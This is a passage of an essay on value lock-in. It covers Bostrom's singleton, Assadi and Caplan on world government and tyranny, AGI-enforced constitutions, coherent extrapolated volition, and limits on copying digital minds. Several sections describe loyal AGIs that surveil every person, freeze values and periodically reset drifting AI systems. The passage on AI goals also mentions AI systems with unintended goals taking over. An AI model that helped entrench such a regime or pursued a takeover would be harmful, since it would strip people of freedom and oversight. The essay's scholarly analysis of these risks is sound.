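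Bostrom considers whether conflict might produce a similar result without any plan. Advanced minds may be able to commit permanently and verifiably to an alliance. If a war broke out, some eudaemonic agents might join the winning side on good terms and be secure from then on. But an alliance that nobody could leave or defeat would itself be a singleton, reached by a destructive and dangerous route. According to Tomasik, Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom's evidence is the long historical trend towards political integration on ever larger scales.

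### Assadi's three conditions

Assadi allows for more ways out, since any one of his three conditions might be enough, though none of them guarantees success.

A world government is the most obvious way to restrict practices that give their users an advantage but that nobody wants in the long run. Countries might form one voluntarily by giving existing international bodies more and more power, or one state or alliance might conquer the rest. Assadi points out that Britain's share of world output rose from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent in the industrial revolution. A similar leap could take a country from 15 per cent today to 95 per cent. The government would also have to last, and even a million years is only a tiny fraction of the time that Earth can still support life.

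Strong coordination among many powers could have the same effect without a common ruler. Assadi's example comes from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how people manage shared resources. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered fishing spots. They drew lots for a starting spot and moved to the next one each day. Anyone who cheated took a spot from someone who would be there to notice, so the fishers could enforce the rules themselves.

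States find this harder because they hide information about their strength and cannot bind their future leaders. One suggestion is that each party to a treaty hand over a large deposit, which it loses if it breaks the rules. Another is that rivals jointly build machines to enforce an agreement, but Assadi doubts that they could always trust the machines. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest wrote software for checking nuclear weapons before they were dismantled. The software had to look legitimate to expert judges while secretly giving false results. The winning program could identify an object containing very little nuclear material as a real weapon, so a country could claim credit for destroying a warhead it had kept.

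Bostrom would count a sufficiently stable alliance as a singleton, so he and Assadi partly agree here. They differ more over Assadi's remaining condition, a strong defensive advantage. The hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands may once have had one, because farmers could not reach them before seafaring improved. In the arithmetic above, a rival that has grown eleven times larger is no threat to a country it cannot invade. The rival can still claim everything that has no owner, so a defensive advantage protects people from losing in Bostrom's first sense but not in his second.

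Multiplying the chances that each condition is absent gives a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future. Guive Assadi puts his own figure at around one tenth in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*. To get a lower bound below 1 per cent while treating the three conditions alike, someone would have to give each almost a four in five chance of holding, even if the ones before it had failed.

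The true probability could be well above the minimum. The interviewer suggests that competition might start again inside a world government, and Assadi agrees this is a good point. The suggestion resembles Hanson's argument that people would compete for the favour of whoever grants permission to reproduce. Bostrom's separate tax codes would be an obvious target for such competition, since each group of minds would gain by persuading officials to classify it as eudaemonic.

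Assadi also puts his doubts about steering history into a formula. He defines the tractability of the problem as

P(value erosion) − P(value erosion, given an effort to prevent it),

where value erosion means that competition permanently destroys most of what the future could have been worth. He expects the difference to be small. In the Hear This Idea interview he is more hopeful about promoting cooperation between states than about a world government, partly because cooperation would also reduce the risk of war. He guesses that an evolutionary future would probably be better than nothing, and would try to improve on it only if this did not involve extreme risks.

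### The danger of the enforcer

The extreme risk he has in mind is a worldwide tyranny. He takes the argument from Bryan Caplan's *The totalitarian threat* (2008). Caplan, an economist, thinks that free neighbours weaken a totalitarian state because its leaders can see that people live better elsewhere. A global regime could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even help it, Caplan argues, because a regime can follow the rule "Avoid all change" more easily than it can work out which changes would threaten its power.

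In a 2005 post on Econlib, Caplan describes a dilemma for totalitarian regimes. To last, they have to pass power to successors who still believe in the system. But while free countries exist, a totalitarian state must let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and what those leaders learn may destroy their faith in the system. Caplan therefore names two great dangers: any technology that solves the succession problem, and movement towards world government.

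A strict freeze would supply both, since it needs a world authority to enforce it and includes a way to ensure that future leaders hold the same values as present ones. If the leaders did not age, they would not need successors. The regime's official purpose would be to avoid change, so it would already be following Caplan's easier rule. Bostrom's taxes also need a world authority, but they are less dangerous in this respect because they leave people free to change their minds about whether it governs well.

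In a later Econlib post (2008), Caplan guesses that there is a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. The risk is higher once a world government exists, because such a regime would have to be one. If there is a 50 per cent chance that a world government will form in that time, Caplan's figure implies a 10 per cent chance that it will become a lasting tyranny. Assadi's minimum for an evolutionary future is also 10 per cent. The two risks are not necessarily equally serious, because Assadi's guess is only a minimum and an evolutionary future might turn out to be tolerable, whereas hardly anyone would say that of a global tyranny.

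Others think the danger is less likely but still take it seriously. A writer on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy thinks that even if a world government formed, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be far below 50 per cent. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that getting there involves several unlikely steps, starting with control over a large part of the world. A singleton that policed reproduction would already have that control, so the argument is less reassuring about Bostrom's plan than about the world as it is.

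A world government could harm people without becoming totalitarian, and the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* points out that they could not escape its policies by moving abroad. A federation might solve this for many laws by letting each region set its own. Rules about creating minds would be an exception, because a region that opted out would become the fast-growing rival that Bostrom fears.

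Bostrom replies that a singleton need not be a tyranny. It could be a democratic world government, a benevolent superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a moral code that everyone shares and that provides for its own enforcement. It might be minimal and hardly disturb anyone's life. It also would not have to forbid novelty, since it could let people experiment and then step in if something threatened its basic laws. In this respect it would be much freer than the static society he rejects.

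However, his list also includes a world dictatorship, so his definition of a singleton allows one. The tasks he gives a singleton also favour its more intrusive forms. Suppose that the tax in the earlier example misses 1 per cent of the outsourcers' wealth. This untaxed wealth grows at 3 per cent a year while all other wealth grows at about 2.5 per cent, so its share of the country's total rises from 0.5 per cent to about 5 per cent after 500 years and 40 per cent after 1,000. Evaders inside the singleton therefore have the same effect as the rival state outside it, though more slowly at first. A ban on copying would have to be stricter still, because a single illegal copier with enough computers could exceed eight billion copies in 33 days by doubling its numbers every day.

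An authority that has to find almost every evader needs to know a great deal about everyone. Bostrom says that advances in surveillance and lie detection could help a singleton to form. A commenter on the forum post *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* quotes his later argument that comprehensive surveillance and global governance would protect civilisation from many dangers at once, and notes that Bostrom goes on to discuss the drawbacks. In the 2004 paper he concedes that creating a singleton might raise the risk of a permanent and oppressive global regime, and he separates the question of what to do now from whether a singleton would eventually be necessary.

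Bostrom's argument for a singleton applies only if the default course of evolution is bad, and he says nobody knows whether it is, so waiting remains an option. A government set up too early could become a tyranny, and the danger it was meant to prevent might never arrive. But if the number of uploads began to double in days, there might be no time to set one up afterwards. People who wait would therefore need to decide in advance what evidence would change their minds, and to prevent mass copying until they had acted.

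## A constitution of fixed values enforced by artificial general intelligence

Bostrom's singleton must stop any internal group from overturning its basic laws, but he does not explain how it could do this for longer than past governments have lasted. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman offer a detailed answer in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*. They argue that loyal machines could take over every essential task that a government now entrusts to people, who die, change their minds and sometimes rebel. A government run by such machines could carry out a value freeze, or almost any other programme.

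### How the enforcement would work

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill condenses their argument into four steps. He imagines that a dominant power, which might be a country, a company, an alliance or a world government, wants to keep some constitution forever. It would:

1. build an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it;
2. give that AGI the means to do so, either by letting it run the country or by designing all police and military robots to obey the constitution and consult the AGI in doubtful cases;
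3. store copies of the AGI in many places;
4. reload the original from time to time, to check that the systems doing the daily work, which change as they learn, still have the same goals.

He compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means, instead of leaving the question to the Supreme Court.

Rival countries could enforce a treaty in much the same way, if each could verify that the other's robots would obey it. Finnveden and colleagues add that groups with different values could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise between them. A freeze meant to preserve diversity would need AI designed this way, because its constitution would have to be a bargain among many value systems, perhaps with a guaranteed share of resources for each.

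The constitution could include a stored mind as well as a text. The founders could preserve copies of their own brains, if that becomes possible, or an AGI that had questioned them at length about difficult cases. Such a mind could answer questions about what the founders would think of a new technology. Nobody can answer those questions for the people who wrote the Bible, because they left too little information about their views.

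### What error correction can and cannot do

Error correction stops stored values from decaying. Suppose that each copy of a bit has a 1% chance of being corrupted each year, and that a program compares the copies annually and restores the majority version. The majority would be wrong about once in 3,400 years with three copies, and about once in 80 million years with nine. The risk falls exponentially as the number of copies grows, and more efficient codes give the same protection with much less storage.

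This arithmetic holds only if the copies fail independently. A meteor could destroy every copy stored in the same place, so the copies have to be far apart. Only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

However, a mind that learns may come to want different things even if its hardware never makes a mistake. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and new experiences can shift them. If the same is true of an AGI, perfect storage will not prevent value drift. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest several precautions:

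- The institution restarts unaltered copies of the original AGI to make important decisions.
- It gives each copy the evidence in a different order and compares their judgments.
- It often resets systems that do routine work.
- Systems that need long experience work under supervisors that have learned less and so have had less chance to drift.

Some arguments might still make the systems disagree or doubt the founding principles. The institution could keep the systems away from those arguments. In the extreme, it could halt philosophy or even technological progress, which would bring back the "fossilized world" that Bostrom rejects. These precautions would block changes that come from careful reflection as well as those that come from corruption. Resetting minds is also an ethical problem. The three authors say it would be seriously wrong to treat human minds this way, and AI systems may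 matter morally too.

### What could still end the regime

Finnveden and colleagues cite Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a one in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or permanently ruining its civilisation. If that risk stayed constant, humanity would have about a 37 per cent chance of avoiding both outcomes for a million years. A civilisation of machines should do better, because it would not catch diseases and could run on stored or nuclear energy during years when dust blocked out the sun. The sun will make Earth uninhabitable for complex life in one to two billion years, so the regime would eventually have to spread to other planetary systems.

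Rebels would face an authority that did not depend on them for soldiers, workers or officials. In the most extreme case, it could assign a loyal AGI to watch each person constantly. In 2022, renting computing power similar to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year for each person watched. The price of computation has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, and a hundredfold drop would lower this cost to under $900 a year.

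The three authors doubt the regime would need to go that far. It might only have to keep others from building very powerful weapons or settling regions of space it did not control. They are less sure about computer security, since a single hack could do more damage in a centralised world than in a divided one.

Alien civilisations could also end the regime if they were already stronger when the two met, and usable energy will eventually run out. Leaving aliens aside, the authors think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, because a society that gave up growth and discovery could stay stable that long.

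### Designing the people who come later

Even a perfect constitution would govern people born after its founders. MacAskill thinks most new beings will probably be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and that parents may eventually choose their children's preferences too. New generations would then no longer change a society's values, so a value freeze would not need to forbid births.

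MacAskill thinks that designed citizens would probably support a dictatorship sincerely, unlike the subjects people often imagine, who secretly hate their rulers, as in *The Handmaid's Tale*. In his view, the regime would therefore have no need to watch them. People already alive might also fix their own values. A religious believer, for example, could make himself unable to doubt, and social pressure might lead less zealous people to fix whatever opinions were respectable at the time.

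Groups with large families would still outgrow the rest unless the designers also chose how many children people want. If everyone wanted just enough children to replace themselves, each group's share of the population would stay roughly constant without a quota. One group that refused to design its children this way could change these shares, so the constitution would have to bind everyone.

This method is gentler than a ban on births because families could still have children, but harsher because somebody else would have settled those children's deepest aims before they could object. Parents and schools already try to influence what children value, but they often fail, which leaves each child a freedom that reliable design of their values would remove.

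### Premises that may fail

The plan requires an AGI that reliably holds the goals its makers intend. In 2023 Finnveden and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knew how to build one. They thought the problem could probably be solved with enough time and investment, because the task is easier than building a safe superintelligence. The system would need only human-level ability, its values could differ slightly from those of its makers, and a dominant government could ban cheaper but less trustworthy rivals. If the problem remains unsolved, they expect AI systems with unintended goals to take over, which would be worse for the plan's supporters than ordinary politics.

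No evidence available by 2026 could show whether an AGI can keep its goals for a million years. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) assumes that goals will persist and asks what would follow. He predicts that by 2050, governing systems built around the values of 2026 will work against people whose values have changed. His evidence is a simulation, which illustrates how a freeze might do harm but cannot show that a freeze would last.

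A second difficulty is that no text covers every case. Suppose a constitution guarantees each person one vote, and a digital mind then makes a thousand copies of itself. The founders may never have considered whether it now has one vote or a thousand and one. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) objects more broadly to fixed lists of principles. If people have hundreds of drives and a list captures ten of them, a powerful machine that follows the list will override the others. It might keep everyone safe by taking away their liberty.

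Storing minds as well as texts helps with this but creates a new problem. To test for value drift, Finnveden and colleagues suggest giving an uninformed copy of the judge a faithful summary of what a better-informed copy now wants, and checking whether the uninformed copy is confident that someone has broken a founding rule. Under this test, a judge modelled on a typical European statesman of 1700 would probably treat votes for women as a betrayal of the founding order, and the institution would reverse what most people today consider an improvement.

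The plan also fails if its rulers turn against each other. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. But human goals are partly selfish, and as Finnveden and colleagues observe, each copy would want its own happiness and might fight the others for it. A coalition of groups with different values would have more to disagree about, starting with whose engineers train the AGI. Giving one central authority the final say on interpreting the constitution would prevent local disputes, but anyone who corrupted that authority would control everything.

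### Hanson's doubts about immortal rulers

MacAskill warned of value lock-in in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Hanson (2022) objects in his review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, that MacAskill mixes up two processes. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and forbids deviation. In the other, nobody takes over, but long competition in a stable environment makes the fittest values the most common. The distinction matters here because a value freeze would use the first process to prevent the second.

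Hanson thinks immortality is far from enough to make values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their aims often change greatly. Software can last forever, but it decays in practice. One of his readers adds that firms age in their own way, as founders leave and the organisation becomes arrogant, bureaucratic and complacent. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and colleagues cite, suggests that ending biological ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years, so most must lose power for other reasons.

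These examples show that a group can lose its values even when nothing forces it to die. They are weaker evidence against the four-step plan, because no firm could restart its founder and ask whether its managers had strayed. Dictators also fall when generals or officials desert them, which loyal machines would not do. But nobody has run an institution of this kind, and it might have weaknesses that no human organisation has had.

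Hanson thinks only one scenario in MacAskill's book seems capable of producing a permanent takeover, in which a single AI quickly becomes far more capable than all of humanity combined. He doubts that this scenario, often called "foom", will happen. Finnveden and colleagues' argument does not depend on foom. It assumes only human-level AGI and a coalition strong enough to dominate the world, though someone would still have to assemble that coalition. MacAskill now argues that even a small lead could become decisive if AI speeds up its own development.

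Hanson also expects any such regime to face rival aliens in roughly a billion years, which is too far off to reassure someone who fears a tyranny.

Hanson's last objection is to MacAskill's remedies. MacAskill wants to limit competition between values long enough for more moral progress. Among other measures, he suggests international norms or laws to prevent any single country from becoming too populous, much as governments stop one company from dominating a market. This would be a mild population restriction, capping each country's population instead of the world's. Hanson replies that any organisation powerful enough to enforce such rules could itself lock in its values, and would probably bring about uniformity much faster than competition would. MacAskill accepts what he calls a lock-in paradox, in which people must lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in. They disagree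 about whether those institutions would stay within their limits.

### The danger of making mistakes permanent

The main ethical objection to a freeze is that present values probably contain serious errors. According to *short summary of what we owe the future*, MacAskill notes that many values that once seemed natural now seem unconscionable. People today are probably only dimly aware of which of their own values will shock later generations. He wants them to learn from the early abolitionists, who attacked slavery when most of their contemporaries accepted it.

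Stein, in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, reports the book's related argument that nobody alive now should settle moral questions for later generations, because they will probably have more insight, just as people today differ in judgment from their ancestors. Yudkowsky notes that racial segregation on American buses was within living memory when he wrote. He suggests that other practices might look just as bad in future, such as keeping chimpanzees in cages or even sending children to school.

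MacAskill also uses history to show how long one set of values can dominate. Confucianism was a fairly obscure school of thought in China until it rose under the Han dynasty, and it then remained influential for more than a thousand years. Rulers have often used violence to make their values last. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes the crusade that Pope Innocent III launched in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. A freeze that protected diversity would forbid such purges, but a ruler who wanted to carry one out could use the same enforcement system.

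*On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes MacAskill's conclusion that, if some lock-in is certain, the surviving values should be open-minded and "morally exploratory". He thinks removing the risk of lock-in altogether would be even better.

Defenders can reply that a freeze on terminal values alone would still let people correct some mistakes. A society might sacrifice people to a rain god because it thinks the crops will otherwise fail. If its members care about survival, they will stop once they learn how rain forms, even if their aims never change. This reply answers the objection for errors of fact, but not for people who value domination or cruelty for their own sake.

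Another reply is that later values may be worse. People naturally see history as progress when it leads to their own opinions. Values can change because of propaganda, conquest or chance as easily as through good arguments. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia entry on Yudkowsky's work, describes a possible future a thousand years from now in which people have accidentally reduced themselves to permanent bliss while trying to alter their brains. Change can also be disastrous much sooner. Stalin's regime, which had not existed a generation earlier, killed around a million people in the Great Terror.

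A society that doesn't lock in its values also risks being taken over by someone who will lock in their own. MacAskill acknowledges that declining to lock in good values may look reckless if fascists could later seize power, but he points out that a fascist could say the same about the risk of liberal democracy. By this argument, every regime has a reason to freeze its values before anyone else does, whether those values are good or bad. The argument better supports a narrower measure, such as a permanent rule that no group may take control of everything.

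### Freeze or wait, in numbers

A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Let 1 be the value of the best achievable future and 0 the value of an empty one. Suppose that freezing present values yields 0.3 for certain. Waiting yields 0.8 if values improve, which has probability p, and 0.1 if they drift in a bad direction. Waiting is then worth

0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.7p.

Freezing is better only if the expected value of waiting is less than 0.3, which requires the probability of improvement, p, to be below 2/7, or about 29 per cent. On these numbers, someone who thinks values are more likely to get worse than to improve can still have reason to wait, because an improvement would gain much more than bad drift would lose.

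The threshold depends heavily on what happens after a bad turn. If people could notice the drift and stop it at a value of 0.25, freezing would be better only if p were below about 9 per cent. Suppose instead that waiting carries a 10 per cent chance of capture by a regime as bad as the best future is good, which counts as −1. Waiting is then worth 0.9(0.1 + 0.7p) − 0.1, and the threshold rises to about 49 per cent.

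But a freeze needs a powerful central authority, and a tyrant could capture that too. If this risk is also 10 per cent, freezing is worth only 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.17, and the threshold returns to 29 per cent. The risk of tyranny is therefore a reason for a freeze only if the freeze makes tyranny less likely. Caplan's argument about world government gives some reason to think a freeze might make tyranny more likely.

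In the original example, someone who cares only about avoiding the worst case would freeze however large p was, since 0.3 is better than 0.1. But the 0.3 is open to dispute, because a person who measures the future purely by present values will rate a successful freeze close to 1 and regard nearly every later change as a loss. Only someone who already accepts that present values may be wrong would rate a freeze as low as 0.3.

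### Extrapolating values instead of freezing them

Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, is meant to correct such errors without leaving the result to chance. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish to be. It would also predict how they would influence one another as they developed, and then act on the wishes they would share.

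Yudkowsky illustrates the basic idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and wants to help Fred will not simply hand him box A. Applying the same reasoning is much more ambitious when Fred's mistake concerns morality and he would need years of learning to see it.

The system would take into account how strong and clear people's wishes were. If 60 per cent of people had a mild, confused wish and 10 per cent strongly and clearly opposed it, the minority might prevail. Yudkowsky also wants it to be easier for people's extrapolated wishes to prevent something than to impose it. Where the wishes differ, the machine should leave people alone. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone might agree that a machine should not kill them but disagree about pizza toppings. This would protect only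 some of today's diversity. If people would agree about religion once they were better informed, for instance, the system would have no reason to preserve their present differences.

Another of Arbital's examples shows how Yudkowsky's scheme differs from a freeze. If the ancient Greeks had fixed their own values in a superintelligence, they might have told it to pursue glorious deaths in battle. Under Yudkowsky's scheme, they would have asked it what they would want after learning more and hearing more arguments. The system would also change into something else or shut down if people's extrapolated wishes were against being governed this way.

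In the calculation above, extrapolation aims for 0.8 without risking bad drift, but it is a much harder engineering problem, and a mistake could be worse than either drift or a freeze. Arbital recommends the scheme only for builders who are extremely confident that they can give an AI a very complicated goal, and advises against trying it with the first advanced system.

Checking the result would be difficult too. The Greeks might cancel the plan because they saw no glorious deaths in the extrapolated future. A society that judges the result by its present values could end up with much the same outcome as a freeze, but one that refuses to look might miss a fatal mistake. Arbital suggests letting one person see the result and answer only yes or no, which limits the temptation to interfere but relies heavily on that person's judgment.

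Some wishes might remain bad even after extrapolation. Arbital gives the hypothetical example of 90 per cent of people still wanting to own artificial minds as slaves. It suggests giving a veto to the extrapolated wishes of those who built the system. After a veto, the system would try again without the parts of people's wishes that would disregard others if they had the power. The artificial minds would have no say at either stage.

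The way people bargain over the result matters as well. Suppose that each person starts with an equal chance of becoming dictator and then trades that chance for influence. If 1 per cent of people want to create a hell that is 100 times as bad as everyone else's preferred future is good, this lottery is worth

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

to the others. They would rather have an empty future than take the gamble, so the 1 per cent could demand almost anything. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky credits this problem to Thomas Cederborg and agrees that it rules out such a lottery as the starting point.

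The scheme does count only people now alive, at least at first. Arbital specifies "currently existing humans", and the 2004 paper refers to the billions of people then living. This would include young children, isolated tribes and any frozen patients who could be revived, but not the dead, other animals or intelligent beings elsewhere. Arbital argues that the living could still choose to consider these others, whereas including them from the start would lock in a decision that might be mistaken. The boundary is also simple, and any living people left out by a narrower one could object.

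Future generations would have no weight of their own, though the living could take their wishes into account, and Arbital says they should. The scheme would not restrict births, and because nobody would gain influence by having more children, it would remove one of the main reasons to do so. A reader of the entry doubts that counting only the living is as natural as it seems, since someone with many children could just as easily propose counting the people who would have existed in future generations.

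Closing the roll would also give groups a reason to add members before the closing date. A group that expected the closure could have as many children as possible beforehand, though at short notice the length of pregnancy would limit how many it could add. If the roll included digital minds, one of them could make a million copies of itself the night before the roll closed.

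## Limits on the creation and copying of digital minds

A mind that can make a million copies of itself would be a problem for ordinary elections as well as for Yudkowsky's scheme. If copies are persons and every person has one vote, the side that can afford the most copies wins. Someone who thinks governments should not decide how many children people have may therefore still want to limit copying.

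### How soon copies could win an election

Suppose that ten billion people can vote and that one digital mind joins them. It copies itself once a month, and so does every copy. After n months there are 2^n of these minds, and they outnumber everyone else when

2^n > 10^10, or n > 33.2.

They therefore hold a majority after 34 months. The table also shows what happens if a government pays everyone an equal basic income from a fixed fund of $100 trillion a year.

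| Months | Minds in the copied group | Share of all votes | Basic income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Almost none | $10,000 |
| 24 | 17 million | 0.2% | $9,983 |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 10% | $9,030 |
| 34 | 17 billion | 63% | $3,680 |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 99% | $90 |

After two years the group is still too small to decide most elections, so a government that waited for clear signs of trouble would have only months left to act.

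There may not be enough computers to copy digital minds quickly. Every copy needs hardware, and if the amount of hardware doubled every year, copies would take about 33 years to become a majority of the population. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that manufacturers can quickly build more machines as long as the minds running on them earn enough to cover the cost. They expect that population changes that would take humans several centuries could then happen within a fraction of one lifetime.

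Copying would also spread values more reliably than birth does. Some children leave even Amish communities, whereas an exact copy starts with all the opinions of the original. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, share the fear that unregulated evolution would override the values of existing electorates. They argue that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

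### Why growth in resources would not keep up

The basic income in the table falls so steeply partly because the fund never grows. In reality the copies would work, and total wealth would rise. But Shulman and Bostrom think competition could push wages down towards the cost of keeping a machine running, which may be less than a human needs to survive. At that wage, the copies would have little left to tax after paying for their electricity.

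Dividing the fund according to need would not help humans either. If the same sum buys a human one more day of life or a digital mind one more year, a government trying to do the most good will spend it on the digital mind.

A formula shows why, as Bostrom argued, settling space could not keep pace with free copying. A civilisation that expands in every direction at a constant speed reaches a volume of space proportional to t³, where t is the time since it set out. A population that copies itself freely is proportional to 2^(t/d), where d is its doubling time. Resources per person are then proportional to

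t³ / 2^(t/d),

which eventually falls towards zero however long the doubling time is.

A civilisation that has been expanding for 100 years will hold eight times as much space after another 100. Its population can double only three times in that century without making the average person poorer, but a population that doubles every month would reach that limit in three months. Better technology could let each star support more people, but even a millionfold improvement would allow only about twenty more months of such growth.

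The growth rate that keeps average resources constant is 3/t, or 3 per cent a year after the first century and 0.3 per cent after a thousand years. The number of persons can therefore rise forever, as long as its growth rate falls at this pace. This argument supports a cap that rises over time, not a permanent ban.

Human births would eventually run into the same limit. According to Bostrom and Shulman, a society with digital minds would need rules on reproduction in the short run to keep any universal safety net, whereas a society of humans could go without such rules for a very long time.

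### Limits that people might accept for themselves

Shulman and Bostrom test whether such rules are fair by imagining humans with the same abilities. If people could use a machine to make a baby from garden waste every few minutes, a few of them would probably make far more children than they could support. Societies would soon restrict this to keep their welfare systems from going bankrupt. If people could duplicate themselves as adults, societies would probably also change their constitutions so that nobody could win elections by copying themselves. Restrictions that humans would accept in these circumstances may also be fair to digital minds.

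The two philosophers mention three possible rules. Would-be parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet their offspring's needs, a government might issue a limited number of permits, or anyone who makes a duplicate might have to share their vote with it.

A bond would slow copying a great deal. If a mind costs $1,000 a year to run and safe investments return 2 per cent, the parent must deposit $50,000 for each copy, or $50 billion for a million copies. The group could then multiply only as fast as its savings grew. A bond would protect the welfare budget better than it would protect elections, because a rich faction could still create voters for $50,000 each, or $500 each if computing became a hundred times cheaper.

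Permits could protect both, since the government would decide how many new minds each group may create. But they would also give every group a reason to fight for control of the office that issues them. Hanson gave this warning about any rules on who may reproduce.

Hanson prefers taxes to bans. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he expects cheap copying to lower wages but raise total wealth, so he thinks everyone could do better by accepting uploads, or at worst taxing them, than by delaying or segregating them. A tax could compensate people who lost their jobs, but it would take money from very poor copies and give it to comparatively rich humans. It would also leave the voting problem unsolved, because copies could form a majority and vote to abolish the tax.

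*Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Shulman and Bostrom consider limits on digital reproduction probably permissible and probably a good idea. Their paper is slightly more cautious, saying only that such limits may be acceptable if humans would accept the same ones for themselves.

### Whether such limits discriminate

Many restrictions that now look shameful rested on the claim that some group did not matter morally. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy, and they suggest two principles as safeguards. The first is that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one runs on silicon and the other on neurons. The second is that they have the same moral status if they differ only in how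 they came to exist, for example if one grew up and the other is a copy.

These principles seem to rule out giving a copy less than a full vote. In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman reply that equal moral status does not always require equal treatment. Parents may do more for their own children than for strangers without thinking that strangers matter less. Similarly, a society could limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, to make the crime less rewarding and reduce its effects. But the copies would then bear the penalty for their maker's crime.

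Another option is to let digital minds multiply but give them values that protect the people already here. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold existing rights and that design later generations to want the same. This would lock in a few values among the newcomers and leave everyone else free to change theirs.

Many people would object if parents edited a child's genes to instill a desire, because this bypasses the child's own will. The two philosophers see two differences in the case of digital minds. A programmer has to give a new mind some preferences, so there may be no neutral default. An engineered human might also feel torn between the added desire and deeper ones, whereas a designer could perhaps give a digital mind a single, consistent set of wishes. The later paper warns that one unusually obedient mind could copy itself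 into a vast exploited class whose members had all consented to their treatment.

### A bargain over resources

Shulman and Bostrom also propose a compromise over wealth. They use the term super-beneficiary for a being that gets far more well-being from the same resources than any human could. Digital minds might qualify because they are cheap to run, think faster or feel more intense pleasure. If super-beneficiaries received 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans received 0.01 per cent, someone who wants only to maximise total well-being would find this almost as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Humans could still be very rich. If digital workers made the economy a million times larger, 0.01 per cent of it would be a hundred times the whole present economy.

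This bargain would protect human beings much better than it would protect the present balance of values. Every existing religion and way of life could survive in comfort, but together they would control only one ten-thousandth of the world's resources. Bostrom and Shulman later suggest that existing humanity should perhaps control a much larger share, such as 10 per cent, though they think the case for this is weaker than the case for giving everyone a fantastically good life.

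Neither paper recommends banning digital minds. The later paper says that superintelligent digital minds should come into existence, thrive and help shape the future. It also advises against making many specific permanent choices early, and this advice applies equally to a permanent cap and a value freeze. The paper presents these views tentatively and says it was too early, as of 2023, to call for government regulation.

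### Different reasons for a moratorium

Others want to temporarily stop the creation of all digital minds, but few of them aim to protect existing voters or their values. To prevent suffering, for example, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger calls in *Artificial Suffering* (2021) for a worldwide ban until 2050 on all research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so.

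Metzinger argues that nobody should risk greatly and irreversibly increasing suffering in the universe without very good reasons. Conscious machines might suffer in enormous numbers, and without a good theory of consciousness or suffering, nobody can calculate the risk. Commercial pressure could increase the risk, because a machine that suffers when it fails might learn faster. He thinks the ban could end early or continue after 2050, depending on what researchers discover.

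He also looks for ways to make suffering impossible. He considers four conditions necessary for suffering. Two are that the being is conscious and that it has a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences the pain as its own. If engineers could reliably block any one of the four, his reason for the ban would no longer apply. He admits that the research needed to understand suffering might produce the first machine that suffers.

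The article *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) argues that Metzinger's case for a ban is unsound as it stands because it rests on a category error, which means treating something as a kind of thing it is not. If machines can't be conscious, the ban prevents no suffering. But Metzinger's argument requires only serious uncertainty about whether they can be, so a critic would have to show that machine consciousness is impossible or extremely unlikely.

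Another reason to wait is that people may not yet be able to treat digital minds well. The blog post *Ten arguments for digital minds governance* notes that these minds will be cheap to copy but may be expensive to protect. A state may be able to investigate the abuse of a billion minds, but not of the two billion that exist a month later. The post suggests that governments might start with the simplest policy, preventing anyone from creating digital minds.

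A companion post, *Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance*, argues that prevention should end once the reasons for it no longer apply. It describes four kinds of condition for ending it:

- **Lower risk:** large-scale suffering or interference with AI safety has become unlikely.
- **Better technology:** people can reliably monitor how a digital mind is faring, for instance.
- **Better knowledge:** experts largely agree on which systems are digital minds and what is good for them.
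- **Ready institutions:** voters support a different policy, and there are bodies able to protect the new minds.

The post adds that the conditions should be stricter if the change would be hard to reverse. A society that regretted its decision could stop creating digital minds and still protect those that already existed.

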